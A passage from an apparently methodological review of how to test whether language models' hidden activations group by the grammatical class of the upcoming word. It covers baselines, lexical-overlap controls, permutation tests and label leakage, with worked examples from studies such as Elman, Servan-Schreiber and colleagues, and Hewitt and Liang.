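In an invented training text, "the" might be followed by "dog" three times, "cake" once and "old" once. The word "a" might be followed by "dog" twice, "cake" twice and "old" once, and "will" might be followed by "run" three times and "sleep" twice.

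| Last word | dog | cake | old | run | sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| will | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Measured by word counts, the distance between "the" and "a" is 0.28, while "will" is 0.98 from "the" and 0.94 from "a". Counts therefore place some contexts that end in different words close together, which there is no reason to expect of random weights. Counts can group contexts quite strongly by the class of the next word without training a network.

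The counts must not include the test text. Many word pairs occur only once, and if that occurrence is in the test text, the only nonzero entry in the pair's count vector is for the word that comes next. The grouping would then look almost perfect. When a pair from the test text never occurs in the training text, the researcher can use the counts for the pair's last word alone.

The length of the count vectors is another difficulty. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, each vector has 20,000 numbers, most of them 0. The GDV gives every number the same weight, so thousands of rare words can outweigh the common ones. Singular value decomposition can first reduce the vectors to as many numbers as the hidden layer has units. Reporting the result for several lengths is worthwhile, since the reduction itself may make the classes more distinct.

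A small artificial language allows an even cleaner comparison, because the true probabilities are known. In *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language*, Stoewer and colleagues used a language of ten adjectives, ten verbs, ten nouns, five pronouns and five question words. Adjectives are followed by nouns, verbs by adjectives, pronouns by verbs and question words by pronouns, with every word in the next class equally likely.

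All ten adjectives therefore have the same list of next-word probabilities, with 0.1 for each noun and 0 for everything else. The distance between any two adjectives is 0, and the distance from an adjective to a verb is 0.45. The classes form perfect clusters because of how Stoewer and colleagues wrote the rules.

The trained network could at best match this baseline, and it fell slightly short. It predicted adjectives after nouns, which the rules don't allow. Since adjectives do follow verbs, this error makes the network's predictions after nouns more like those after verbs.

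The experiment shows that the network approximately learned the transition probabilities. It doesn't show that the network added the word classes, because those probabilities already contained them. It also can't distinguish grouping by the current word's class from grouping by the next word's class. Each of the four classes with a successor leads to a different class, so both groupings give the same result for those four.

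### What beating each baseline shows

The two comparisons test different explanations, so a network can pass one and fail the other.

| Baseline | If the trained network groups better | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, random weights | Training strengthened the grouping | The design and shared recent words may explain the grouping |
| Counts for the last one or two words | The network uses earlier words, or handles word sequences that the counts cover poorly | Short-range word statistics may explain the grouping |

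A trained network that beats an untrained one but not plain word counts has still learned something, because it started with arbitrary codes and had to acquire the statistics through training. The result does show that the text's short-range patterns are enough to produce the grouping, as Thornton argued.

Training may have changed the network even if its GDV is no better than the untrained network's. It may have improved the output layer, or placed the class information in a few directions that barely affect the GDV. Training a separate linear probe on each network's activations can test for the second possibility.

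Hidden layers can also score worse than counts even when the network predicts better than the counts do. A count vector contains only the odds for the next word. An activation vector may also carry the topic, the position in the sentence and other information needed for later predictions, which adds distance between contexts whose next words share a class. Scoring the network's own next-word distribution in the same way helps to show whether a hidden layer's low score comes from poor prediction or from this extra information. If the distribution beats the counts and the hidden layer doesn't, the network predicts better than the counts, but its hidden layer mixes that prediction with other information.

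The Wikipedia network of Immertreu and colleagues predicts several words ahead, so the right baseline counts the words at each later position and discounts those counts by the same γ as the network. The network could predict better than these counts only where they are sparse, by treating a rare word like more common words with similar successors.

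## Ruling out shared words in the preceding text

Even if a trained network groups contexts by the next word's class better than an untrained one, it may be grouping them by the words they share. "She opened the" and "he painted the" both end in "the", which may be enough to make their activation vectors similar. Nouns often follow "the", so a plot coloured by the next word's class would show two neighbouring dots in the noun colour. The plot would look the same if the network represented the word "the" but nothing about nouns. Untrained networks tend to group contexts by recent words, and training could strengthen that tendency.

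It is reasonable for a network to rely on "the", because the word is evidence that a noun is coming. If different words that signal a noun have similar effects on the hidden layer, the activations after "she opened the" should also be fairly close to those after "they sell fresh", even though the two phrases share no words.

Shared words, or *lexical overlap*, can make the vectors of two sentences more similar. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared the vectors of sentence pairs that were mostly identical. Natural English sentences averaged 23.4 words and shared more than 91 percent of them, while five-word sentences shared more than 60 percent. The longer pairs had more similar vectors, and overlap seemed to be the main influence on similarity in every type of model. This is partly expected, because the sentence vectors combined the vectors of the individual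 words.

*Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (2020) built sets of two-word phrases in which shared words were no longer a clue to similar meaning. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021) used the same kind of test on models with extra training. When every pair consisted of the same two words in opposite orders, the models' similarity scores agreed much less with human judgements. Studies of clustering by the next word's class need similar controls, and some are much stricter than others.

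### Windows that share eight words

Surendra and colleagues gave their network nine words at a time, but they don't report how far they moved this window between inputs. If they moved it one word at a time, consecutive windows would share eight of their nine words. A 1,000-word text would then give 991 windows followed by another word, of which at most 111 don't overlap.

This overlap doesn't necessarily create groups by word class. Neighbouring windows often precede words of different classes, so their similarity may even blur the groups. The bigger problem is that the 991 windows provide closer to 111 separate pieces of evidence. An ordinary permutation test treats the windows as independent, so its p-value can be too small.

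The simplest solution is to move the window at least nine words at a time. To keep all the windows, a researcher can change the permutation test so that it shifts the whole list of labels along the text by a random distance instead of shuffling the labels. Labels pushed past the end reappear at the beginning. The labels stay in their original order but no longer match the windows.

The overlap is even larger for models that read from the beginning of a text, since each context contains all of the one before it. For these models, it is safest to take each context from a different document. But contexts from different documents can still both end in "the", so separating the contexts is not enough to rule out shared words.

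### A baseline that knows only the current word

Suppose 100 contexts end in "the", with a noun following 70 of them and an adjective following 30. Another 100 end in "will", with a verb following 80 and an adverb following 20. Always guessing "noun" after "the" and "verb" after "will" would be right 75 percent of the time, using only the last word. A probe that predicts the next word's class from activation vectors must therefore be more than 75 percent accurate to give any evidence that the network uses earlier words.

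The bigram counts described earlier are one baseline of this kind. Another is a probe trained on the vectors that enter a transformer's first block, which contain only the current word and its position. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on these vectors and on later layers, and used the result from these vectors as a baseline.

Beating a baseline that uses only the current word shows that the activations carry other information, but that information could be another shared word. "They want to" and "we want to" share their last two words, and a verb is likely after both. A network that represented only the last two words would beat the baseline without clustering differently worded phrases that precede verbs.

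### Comparing pairs of contexts

A stricter control compares pairs of contexts chosen for the words they share. The word "to" is useful here because different classes can follow it:

- "They want to" and "we walked to" have the same current word, but a verb may follow the first ("leave") and a noun the second ("school").
- "They want to" and "she must" have no word in common, but a verb may follow both.

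If the next word's class affects the activation vectors, it should do so both when two contexts have the same current word and when they share no words. The table gives invented average distances between activation vectors for two networks. For simplicity, every pair of contexts either has the same current word or shares no words. The current word is the same in 40 percent of the pairs whose next words belong to the same class, and in 10 percent of the pairs whose next words belong to different classes.

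| Pairs of contexts (invented distances) | Same coming class | Different coming classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, same current word | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Network A, no word in common | 9.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Network A, all pairs | 7.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Network B, same current word | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Network B, no word in common | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Network B, all pairs | 7.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

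In both networks, contexts whose next words share a class are 7.0 apart on average, and other pairs are 10.0 apart. A score that uses all pairs, such as the GDV, therefore can't distinguish the two networks.

Network B does not represent the next word's class at all. Its activations are closer for contexts followed by the same class only because those contexts more often end in the same word. In network A, the next word's class accounts for 1.5 of the difference of 3.0, and shared words account for the other 1.5.

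Both rows matter because a network can show a class effect in one and not the other. If it has learned only what usually follows each single word, it may place contexts ending in "must" near contexts ending in "will", but it would treat "want to" and "walked to" alike, so class would make no difference among contexts with the same current word. If it separates "want to" from "walked to" but doesn't place "want to" near "must", it uses earlier words without grouping different contexts by class.

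After "the", even a perfect network often can't predict whether an adjective or a noun comes next, so a comparison restricted to "the" could miss a real class effect. Words such as "to" are better, because the words before them often determine the class of the next word. The inputs may still be similar when two contexts share no words, as "der" and "ein" may have been in the German study. If the next word is the same in both contexts, the pair provides little evidence about classes.

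*Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses a related design for words that can belong to more than one class, such as "walk" and "run". It averages the vectors for each word in each class and splits the averages into parts. The same idea works with the current word w and the class k of the coming word:

v(w, k) = m + a(w) + b(k) + c(w, k)

Here v(w, k) is the average activation vector for contexts that end in w and precede a word of class k, and m is the overall average. a(w) depends only on the current word, b(k) only on the next word's class, and c(w, k) on the combination of the two. Activations can group by the next word's class across different current words only if b(k) is sizeable. If c(w, k) is large and b(k) is small, the network separates the two uses of "to" in a way that doesn't carry over to other words.

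Plate's warning about averages also applies here. Many of the contexts that end in "to" before a verb contain "want to" or "have to", so shared earlier words can still influence the result.

### Estimating both effects at once

Real contexts share words to different degrees, and a regression can take this into account. It predicts the distance between two contexts from several properties of the pair. For network A, the formula would be

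distance = 10.5 − 5 · W − 1.5 · C

W is 1 if the two contexts have the same current word and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if their next words belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. For two contexts that share both, the formula gives 10.5 − 5 − 1.5 = 4.0, as in the table. For network B, the coefficient of C would be 0.

A researcher can add more terms to the regression, such as whether the second-to-last words match, how similar the input vectors are, or whether both contexts come from the same document. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) applied this method to brain activity. It regressed differences between activity patterns on differences between several models' vectors, and controlled for an untrained GPT model, the length of the text and the part of the experiment. A regression on activation vectors can also control for the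 untrained baseline by including the distance between the same two contexts in the untrained network.

Ordinary significance tests don't work for such a regression. A thousand contexts form 499,500 pairs, but each context appears in 999 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. A permutation test avoids this problem if it repeats the whole regression after each shuffle.

The shuffling should exchange labels only between contexts with the same current word, such as two contexts that end in "to". Every shuffled version then keeps the link between the current word and the next word's class, so this link can't produce a low p-value. If every current word in the sample always precedes the same class, the shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is 1, as it should be, because such a sample can't show whether activations cluster by the current word or by the next word's class.

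Regression is the most complete of these controls, but it depends on describing the overlap correctly. In a recurrent network, sharing the last word usually affects the activations more than sharing a word five places earlier. A single term for the number of shared words wouldn't capture this difference, so some of the last word's effect could look like an effect of word class.

### A small grammar with a built-in control

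The material in one early series of experiments included a control for shared current symbols. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained simple recurrent networks on the Reber grammar, the set of rules for letter strings that Kolen later used. They described the experiments in more detail in *Graded State Machines* (1991).

The grammar is a diagram of numbered nodes connected by arrows, each labeled with a letter. Following the arrows from start to end produces a string such as TXS or PTVV. Each of the five letters appears on two arrows, and different letters can follow it in the two places. In a string that begins TXX, for example, S or X can follow the first X, while T or V can follow the second. A network that grouped strings only by their current letter would put both Xs together and predict the next letter badly.

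The main network had three hidden units and was trained to predict the next letter at each point in 60,000 random strings of 3 to 30 letters. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues tested it on 20,000 grammatical strings and 130,000 random ones, 260 of which were grammatical. They counted a letter as predicted if its output was above 0.3, and by that rule the network classified every string correctly as grammatical or ungrammatical.

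The hidden vectors grouped by node, whatever the current letter was. One group contained strings that ended in V and strings that ended in S, because only the end of the string could follow either letter. The three-unit network therefore passed both kinds of comparison, separating contexts that had the same current letter but different successors and grouping contexts that had different current letters but the same successors.

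Kolen's untrained network also separated the two Xs, because it grouped strings by their last two letters. But such grouping gives no reason to expect strings ending in VV and PS to cluster together, so that part of the result is better evidence of learning.

With 15 hidden units, strings that had reached node 1, 2 or 3 instead split into groups according to the arrow they had arrived by. Every arrow into one of these nodes has its own letter, so the groups again followed the current letter. The split didn't affect the predictions, since a network with 15 hidden units and only seven outputs has room for differences that don't change the output. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues describe the neat match in the three-unit network as an exception that arose because the network had so few hidden units.

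In another experiment, a network with 15 units learned 21 strings of at most eight letters. The vectors grouped partly by prediction, partly by current letter and partly by the path through the grammar. The vectors for V all lay together, even though the first and second V in the grammar have different successors. Most other groups followed the predictions. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues explain this by two influences: training moves the vectors for contexts with similar predictions closer together, and each incoming letter has its own effect on the hidden layer. Large language models have thousands of units per layer, so such effects may well persist in them.

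The 1988 study also followed a network through training on a simpler grammar, and the stages show why both kinds of pairs are necessary. Before training, each letter had its own group. After 100 passes through the training strings, letters with similar predictions were grouped together, such as P and S, which can both be followed by X or S. But the vectors for the first and second S in the grammar were almost identical, and so were the predictions. The network gave S an output of 0.36 and X 0.33 after the first S, and 0.37 and 0.33 after the second.

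At that stage, comparing contexts with different current letters would have shown grouping by prediction, but comparing the two Ss would have shown that the network relied almost entirely on the current letter. After about 700 passes, the vectors for the second S had moved away from those for the first S and joined those for the second V. The string can end after either the second S or the second V. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues explain that the network had to learn a stable code for each letter before it could use that code as a memory of what came earlier.

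These results show that hidden vectors can group by what comes next when the current symbol is held constant. They come from inspecting trees, without computing a score, and the grammar has only a handful of letters and nodes. They don't establish whether hidden vectors also group by the next word's class in a natural language.

### Spelling and grammar in *War and Peace*

Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, found a similar mixture in ordinary text. Their network had three LSTM layers of 512 units and predicted an English translation of *War and Peace* one character at a time. They recorded the third layer's activations at each space and line break in the first 250,000 characters, when the network was about to predict the first letter of a word. They then used a density-based algorithm to group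 these activations into 70 clusters.

Many clusters matched a part of speech. One contained 90 percent of the modal verbs, such as "could" and "shall", and another consisted mainly of adjectives. But Hiebert and colleagues labelled each space by the word *before* it, so these labels don't show whether the spaces grouped by the class of the next word.

Shared words and spelling explain much of the pattern. Hiebert and colleagues clustered the LSTM's activations and output gate values. In 71 percent of the clusters, only one or two different words or a common punctuation mark came before the space. One cluster contained only "the". The modal verbs shared their cluster with "just" and "still", possibly because "just" looks like "must" and "still" looks like "will". In a broader analysis of all characters, they found no clusters defined only by the characters that followed.

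One of their examples comes close to a controlled comparison. The network grouped spaces after the possessive "'s", as in "Anna's", but left out those after the "'s" in "it's" and "that's". The last two characters before the space are the same, but the likely next words differ. A noun often follows "Anna's", while words such as "a" or "not" often follow "it's". However, the earlier letters also differ, and "it" and "that" are easy to recognize, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the next word.

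Another cluster contained spaces after "he", "she" and "who", and occasionally "why". Hiebert and colleagues suggest that "why" may belong there because it looks like "who", or because a verb often follows it. Comparing words that are spelled similarly but followed by different kinds of words could have decided between these explanations, but the study didn't include such a test.

### Nonsense sentences

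In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) tried to remove familiar word combinations by replacing every content word in a sentence with a random word of the same class and form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The network then had to give the correct verb form, such as "finds", a higher probability than "find". At least three words separated each verb from the word it had to agree with.

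| Share of correct choices | English | Italian | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original sentences | 81% | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 74% | 86% | 81% | 89% |
| Five-word counts, nonsense sentences | 43% | 53% | 62% | 57% |

The LSTM was somewhat less accurate on nonsense sentences but still much more accurate than a model based on counts of five-word sequences, so it must have learned something about grammar that doesn't depend on familiar combinations of content words. The English result is the least certain because it rests on only 41 original sentences and their nonsense versions.

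The method controls poorly for lexical overlap because Gulordava and colleagues left function words such as "the", "for" and "and" in place, and contexts share these words most often. Two nonsense contexts can still both end in "the". The test also examines the network's predictions of singular and plural forms, not whether its hidden vectors cluster by word class.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell applied the idea to hidden vectors. They trained probes on normal sentences to find which words are grammatically connected, using vectors from BERT, its relative RoBERTa, and GPT-2. They then tested the probes on sentences in which they had replaced many nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had regular English endings, in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". On these sentences, one type of probe found 15.4 percentage points fewer of the connections on average. Another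 type, when used with GPT-2's vectors, did slightly worse than a rule that connects each word to its neighbour.

The probes had thus relied partly on word meanings or on which words tend to occur together. BERT still beat the baseline by 20.4 points with the first type of probe, so part of the result held. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't attribute the drop to the models, since the probes had never seen invented words in training. They recommend also training probes on sentences with invented words, but they had too few such words to do this themselves.

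Later work has made this easier. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) created a nonsense version of C4, a large collection of web text, by exchanging content words with the same detailed tag. It uses real words, so the supply of text is practically unlimited, but it too keeps the function words. Replacing the function words and keeping the content words would be more useful here. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) includes prompts for having a language model write stories in an English whose function words are all invented. If contexts before nouns still grouped together in such stories, the word "the" couldn't be the reason.

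Nonsense sentences also need their own baseline. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far different models agree on which texts are similar. Agreement was highest for natural sentences, followed by lists of real words (0.38), sentences with invented content words (0.34) and lists of invented words (0.31). The models' vectors therefore shared a good deal of structure even for texts with neither normal meaning nor sentence structure, perhaps because of spelling or length. A study of word classes should report how much grouping remains in lists of invented words before attributing the grouping in nonsense sentences to grammar.

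### What the word-class studies checked

Surendra and colleagues report none of these controls for the German novel. They did test the network on chapters not used in training, but those chapters contain the same common words, such as "der" and "ich".

Chater and Conkey didn't control for overlap either, and their comparison with plain word statistics suggests that overlap could explain their result. In their artificial language, the words that precede "cookie" and "bread" are enough to group the two. The vectors they used to build their tree of next words may therefore reflect little more than the preceding word.

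Of the four main experiments, Elman's came closest to comparing contexts with the same current word, as it found separate groups for "boy" at the start and end of a sentence. The Wikipedia network of Immertreu and colleagues cannot be used for such a comparison because its output depends only on the current word.

The missing comparison for the German network would require no new training. Sorting the nine-word test sequences by their ninth word would show whether the groups remain among sequences that end in the same word.

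## Ruling out the identity of the coming word and leaked labels

Two contexts with no words in common can have similar activations because the same word may follow both. For example, "and" could follow both "he closed the door" and "they ate bread". If a network predicts "and" in both places, its activation vectors there may be similar. In a text where most conjunctions are "and", a plot coloured by the class of the next word would then show a cluster of conjunctions, even if the network treated "and", "but" and "or" as unrelated words.

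Researchers can also supply word-class information without meaning to, through the vectors a network has to output or the way they build its vocabulary.

### When one word dominates a class

Suppose a German sample has 100 contexts before a conjunction. In 70 of them the next word is "und" (and), in 20 it is "aber" (but) and in 10 it is "oder" (or). The same word follows both contexts in 54 percent of the 4,950 possible pairs. If another 100 contexts precede 100 different nouns, no pair has the same next word. A network that grouped contexts only by the next word would therefore produce a fairly compact conjunction class and a scattered noun class.

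The GDV weights every class equally, however few different words the class contains. Eight of the 13 classes in the German novel study are closed classes, such as conjunctions, determiners and pronouns, so a few common words could strongly affect its scores. Surendra and colleagues replaced figures such as 18 and 500 with the single word "nummer". If they tagged the text before this step, that word may make up much of the numeral class.

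A network computes its activation vector before the next word arrives, so the vector can reflect that word's identity only as far as the network can predict it. Word identity is therefore a more plausible explanation for the clustering with "und" than with a rare noun.

The simplest control is to leave out all pairs of contexts that have the same next word. Contexts before "und" are then compared only with contexts before other words. Forms of one word, such as "open" and "opened", are best treated as the same word.

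A researcher can also average the activation vectors of all contexts that precede a given word, so that "und" and a rare noun each count as one point. Chater and Conkey did this for the tree they labelled by coming word. The tree separated nouns from verbs, so a few frequent words can't explain that result. But the average for a word that occurs twice is much noisier than the average for "und".

A stricter test holds out a word, such as "open". A researcher sets aside every context that precedes it and finds each one's nearest neighbours among the remaining contexts. Most of these neighbours should precede other verbs if the network groups contexts by class, but they could precede words of any class if it groups them only by the next word. The remaining contexts should include equal numbers from each class, since a large class would otherwise supply most of the neighbours by chance. The search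 should also exclude contexts that end in the same word as the held-out one, because contexts before "open" and "close" often both end in "to".

The same test works for probes. The researcher trains the probe on contexts before some words and tests it on contexts before others.

### Random classes as a baseline

Another approach is to measure how much grouping meaningless classes would produce. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to find out whether a probe reads word classes from a network or memorizes the class of each word. They trained probes to identify the current word's tag from the activations of ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM language model.

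For comparison, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45, drawn according to how common the real tags were. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to learn each word's tag separately. They call this a *control task*, and they call the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones *selectivity*.

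| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made memorizing harder and barely lowered accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, didn't reliably help.

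Comparing results with random tags can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe identified real tags slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read there.

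To adapt the method to the next word, a researcher assigns each vocabulary word a random class and labels every context with the class of the word that follows. All contexts before "dog" still share a label, but the label has nothing to do with grammar.

Suppose that only "dog", "cake", "run" and "sleep" can come next, and that each follows the same large number of contexts. The first three rows of the table give invented average distances for two networks. As in the GDV, W is the average distance within classes and B is the average distance between them.

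| | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, same next word | 2 | 0 |
| Distance, different next words of the same class | 6 | 8 |
| Distance, next words of different classes | 8 | 8 |
| B − W with real classes | 4 | 4 |
| B − W with random classes | 2 | 4 |
| Left after subtracting the random result | 2 | 0 |

With the real classes, about half of the pairs within a class have the same next word. W is therefore (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 for network C and (0 + 8) / 2 = 4 for network D. B is 8 for both, so the real classes alone can't distinguish the two networks.

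A random assignment might put "dog" with "run" and "cake" with "sleep". For network C, W is then (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 and B is (6 + 8) / 2 = 7, so the difference is 2. For network D, W is still 4 and B is still 8. The only other way to mix the classes, "dog" with "sleep" and "cake" with "run", gives the same results. Network D therefore groups contexts by the next word alone, while network C also groups them by class.

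Leaving out pairs with the same next word gives the same answer here, 8 − 6 = 2 for network C and 8 − 8 = 0 for network D. The two methods can differ somewhat in larger vocabularies.

In real text, the random classes must also match the real ones in how much a few words dominate them. If the class that received "und" also received thousands of nouns, "und" would no longer dominate it, and the baseline would be too weak. A researcher can avoid this by swapping classes only between words of similar frequency, such as "und" and "ich".

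Many such exchanges together form a permutation test that shuffles classes among words instead of among contexts. This test is stricter than the ordinary one because a thousand contexts before "und" no longer count as a thousand separate pieces of evidence that conjunctions cluster together.

Subtracting the probe's score on random classes can also hide real clustering. If a network's activations always identified the next word exactly, a probe might learn any random classes perfectly. Selectivity would then be 0 even if the activations before verbs also clustered together. Testing the probe on held-out words avoids this problem, because a word's random class can't be worked out from the random classes of other words.

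### Target vectors that already group by class

In the German novel study, the network had to output the spaCy vector of the next word. According to spaCy's user guide *Word Vectors and Semantic Similarity*, such vectors should be similar for words used in similar contexts. Words of the same class often appear in similar contexts, so the targets probably grouped by class before training began, and under squared error the network's outputs would inherit that grouping.

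Suppose a network has learned these probabilities:

- After "he fed the", "dog" has a probability of 0.8 and "cake" 0.2.
- After "he ate the", "dog" has 0.2 and "cake" 0.8.
- After "they will", "run" has 0.8 and "sleep" 0.2.

With one-hot targets, the best output is the list of probabilities. Suppose instead that each target vector is a single number: 1.2 for "dog", 0.8 for "cake", −0.8 for "sleep" and −1.2 for "run". The best outputs are weighted averages of these targets, which are 1.12, 0.88 and −1.12 for the three contexts.

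| Targets | From "he fed the" to "he ate the" | From "he fed the" to "they will" |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| Vectors that group by class | 0.24 | 2.24 |

The network has the same information about the text in both rows, but the contexts group by class much more clearly in the second row. With one-hot targets, the two noun contexts are closer to each other only because both nouns can follow either context.

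A quick check is to compute the GDV of the target vectors themselves. The researcher replaces each context's activation vector with the target vector of the word that follows, keeps the same labels and leaves out pairs with the same next word. A score near 0 would make leakage unlikely. A clearly negative score would mean that just making reasonable guesses about the next word could produce much of the grouping in the output. Because the outputs are averages, they could score better than the targets even if the network has not improved on the classes it was given.

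The more conclusive test is to retrain the network with one-hot targets. For the German novel, the output layer would then need about 6,100 units, one for each distinct word, instead of 384. A less drastic change is to keep the spaCy vectors but shuffle them among the words, so that the target for "und" might be the original vector for "haus". Each word would still have its own target, but words with similar targets would no longer tend to belong to the same class.

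If the hidden layers still grouped contexts by class, the cause would have to be something other than the targets, possibly the spaCy vectors that the network also receives as input. Shuffling the inputs and the targets in separate runs would show which of them contributes to the grouping. The novel is short enough that several such runs are practical.

This problem doesn't affect Elman's experiment or Chater and Conkey's, because both used one-hot targets.

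### Output vectors that a network learns

A network with a softmax output learns an output vector for each word instead of being given target vectors. If these output vectors cluster by word class, they can also make the activation vectors cluster that way. This isn't label leakage, because the network learned the output vectors from the text.

Derby, Miller and Devereux (2020), in *Analysing Word Representation in the Input and Output Layers*, compared these output vectors with the network's input vectors for words. Many language models use the same table of vectors for input and output, but theirs, an LSTM trained on about a billion words of news, had separate tables. They averaged the vectors of all the words in each sentence and trained probes on the averages.

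The output vectors were better for identifying the tense of the main verb and whether its subject and object were singular or plural. The input vectors were better for identifying the sentence's length and words. Derby and colleagues suggest that the output vectors strongly encode grammatical relations that help predict the next word. They didn't test word classes, but vectors that distinguish tenses and plurals may well separate verbs from nouns too.

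They then built new language models with fixed vectors as either the input or the output table. The results below are perplexities, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Word2Vec is a standard method for learning word vectors from neighbouring words.

| Fixed vectors | Used as input | Used as output |
|---|---|---|
| The LSTM's input vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 |
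| The LSTM's output vectors | 58.1 | 56.0 |
| Word2Vec | 59.3 | 67.4 |

The output vectors worked almost as well as the input vectors for reading words, but the input vectors did not work nearly as well as the output vectors for predicting them. Predicting words therefore seems to require information that ordinary word vectors lack. Surendra and colleagues describe their spaCy vectors as word2vec embeddings, so their targets may have been poorly suited to prediction even if those targets already grouped by word class. But the comparison is loose because their network used squared error instead of softmax.

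Derby and colleagues also calculated, for each word, an activation vector that makes the word as probable as possible, with a small penalty for long vectors. This gives one vector per word without averaging over contexts. Testing whether these vectors group by class would show how the output layer arranges its words. But activations from real contexts may be arranged differently, since, as Derby and colleagues point out, there may be no sentence that produces such a vector.

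### Word-class labels in the vocabulary

Immertreu and colleagues' Wikipedia network predicts probabilities, so its activations can't have inherited clusters from target vectors. But its vocabulary contains word-class labels, because the researchers used a tagger to replace rare words with placeholders such as UNK_NOUN and UNK_VERB. Their description of the training as free of linguistic labels is therefore too strong.

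The published lists of clustered words contain no placeholders, but the study represents each word by the probabilities of its successors, which include the placeholders. Suppose a rare word follows a given adjective 12 percent of the time, and a given verb just as often. After the adjective, the next word is a rare noun 10 percent of the time and a rare adjective 2 percent of the time. After the verb, it is a rare noun 4 percent of the time and a rare adjective 8 percent of the time.

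With a single placeholder for all rare words, the placeholder's probability is 0.12 for both words, so it doesn't distinguish them. With one placeholder per class, the probabilities differ by 0.06 for UNK_NOUN and 0.06 for UNK_ADJ, which makes the distance about 0.085 if nothing else differs. Large probabilities influence such distances most, so a placeholder that combines thousands of rare nouns could matter more than most ordinary words.

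The labels can also influence training less directly. The training target for a word includes the network's own prediction for the word after it. When that next word is a rare noun, the network uses its prediction for UNK_NOUN, which pools what follows all rare nouns. This effect is probably small because, with the study's settings, that prediction makes up only 2 percent of the target when γ = 0.2.

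Placeholders can't explain all of the grouping. When Immertreu and colleagues divided the larger set of words into 120 groups, most whole numbers from 32 to 110 formed one group and those from 0 to 31 another. Names of months often followed the numbers in the second group, which is consistent with their use as days of the month. All of these numbers belong to the same class, so a class label couldn't have separated them. Similarly, UNK_VERB couldn't have separated verbs such as "said" and "stated" from verbs such as "won" and "scored". Most of the grouping would therefore probably remain without the placeholders, although the adjusted Rand index of 0.66 might fall.

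The easiest test, which needs no new training, is to delete the placeholders from each list of probabilities, rescale the rest to add up to 1 and repeat the clustering. This removes the placeholders' direct effect on the clustering but not their effect on training. Retraining with a single placeholder for all rare words would remove both effects. Another run could assign the rare words to several placeholders at random, to check whether any benefit came from the class labels or from having more than one placeholder.

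### Spaces, capitals and word pieces

Large language models don't normally have placeholders for word classes, but their vocabularies can contain similar clues. In many vocabularies, tokens that start a new word include a space, but the English endings "'s" in "Anna's" and "n't" in "don't" do not. Universal Dependencies counts both endings as particles, so contexts before particles might group together partly because the next token continues the written word.

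Capital letters can also indicate word class. English names begin with a capital, as do all German nouns. If a tokenizer splits rare German words, a piece such as "Sch" will mostly begin nouns and names, while "sch" can also begin verbs and adjectives. "Sch" then combines many rare nouns in one vocabulary entry, much as UNK_NOUN does.

A model that reads tokens has no direct access to their letters, but it can learn from the text that tokens with a capital or a leading space occur in different places from those without. Models that build their input vectors from characters, such as Derby and colleagues' LSTM, have more direct access to spelling. Some language software uses spelling clues deliberately. A parsing model in spaCy, for example, starts from each word's lower-case form, beginning, ending and shape, which includes the pattern of capitals.

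For English, a researcher can compare only contexts whose next token starts with a space and a lower-case letter. The researcher can also control for spelling in the random classes by swapping classes only between tokens with the same spacing and capitalization. Neither method works well for German nouns, because few other words are capitalized mid-sentence. A better option for German is to train the network on lower-case text split into whole words, as Surendra and colleagues did.

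## Where the grouping appears inside large transformers

When a transformer reads "she opened the", the vector at "the" initially represents the word "the". By the last block, the model has to predict a next word such as "door" or "box" from that vector. Somewhere in between, vectors should start to group less by the current word and more by the class of the next word.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored every layer of a large language model for grouping by the word class of the next word. The closest is Abrahao's work on neural collapse, which grouped contexts by the category of the next token and followed the grouping through training, but only in the second-to-last layer. Most evidence about the other layers concerns the exact next word or the class of the current word, and the rest comes from small networks.

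### From the current word to the next one

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained three transformers on the same news text, each with six layers of 512 units. One predicted the next word, one filled in hidden words and one translated.

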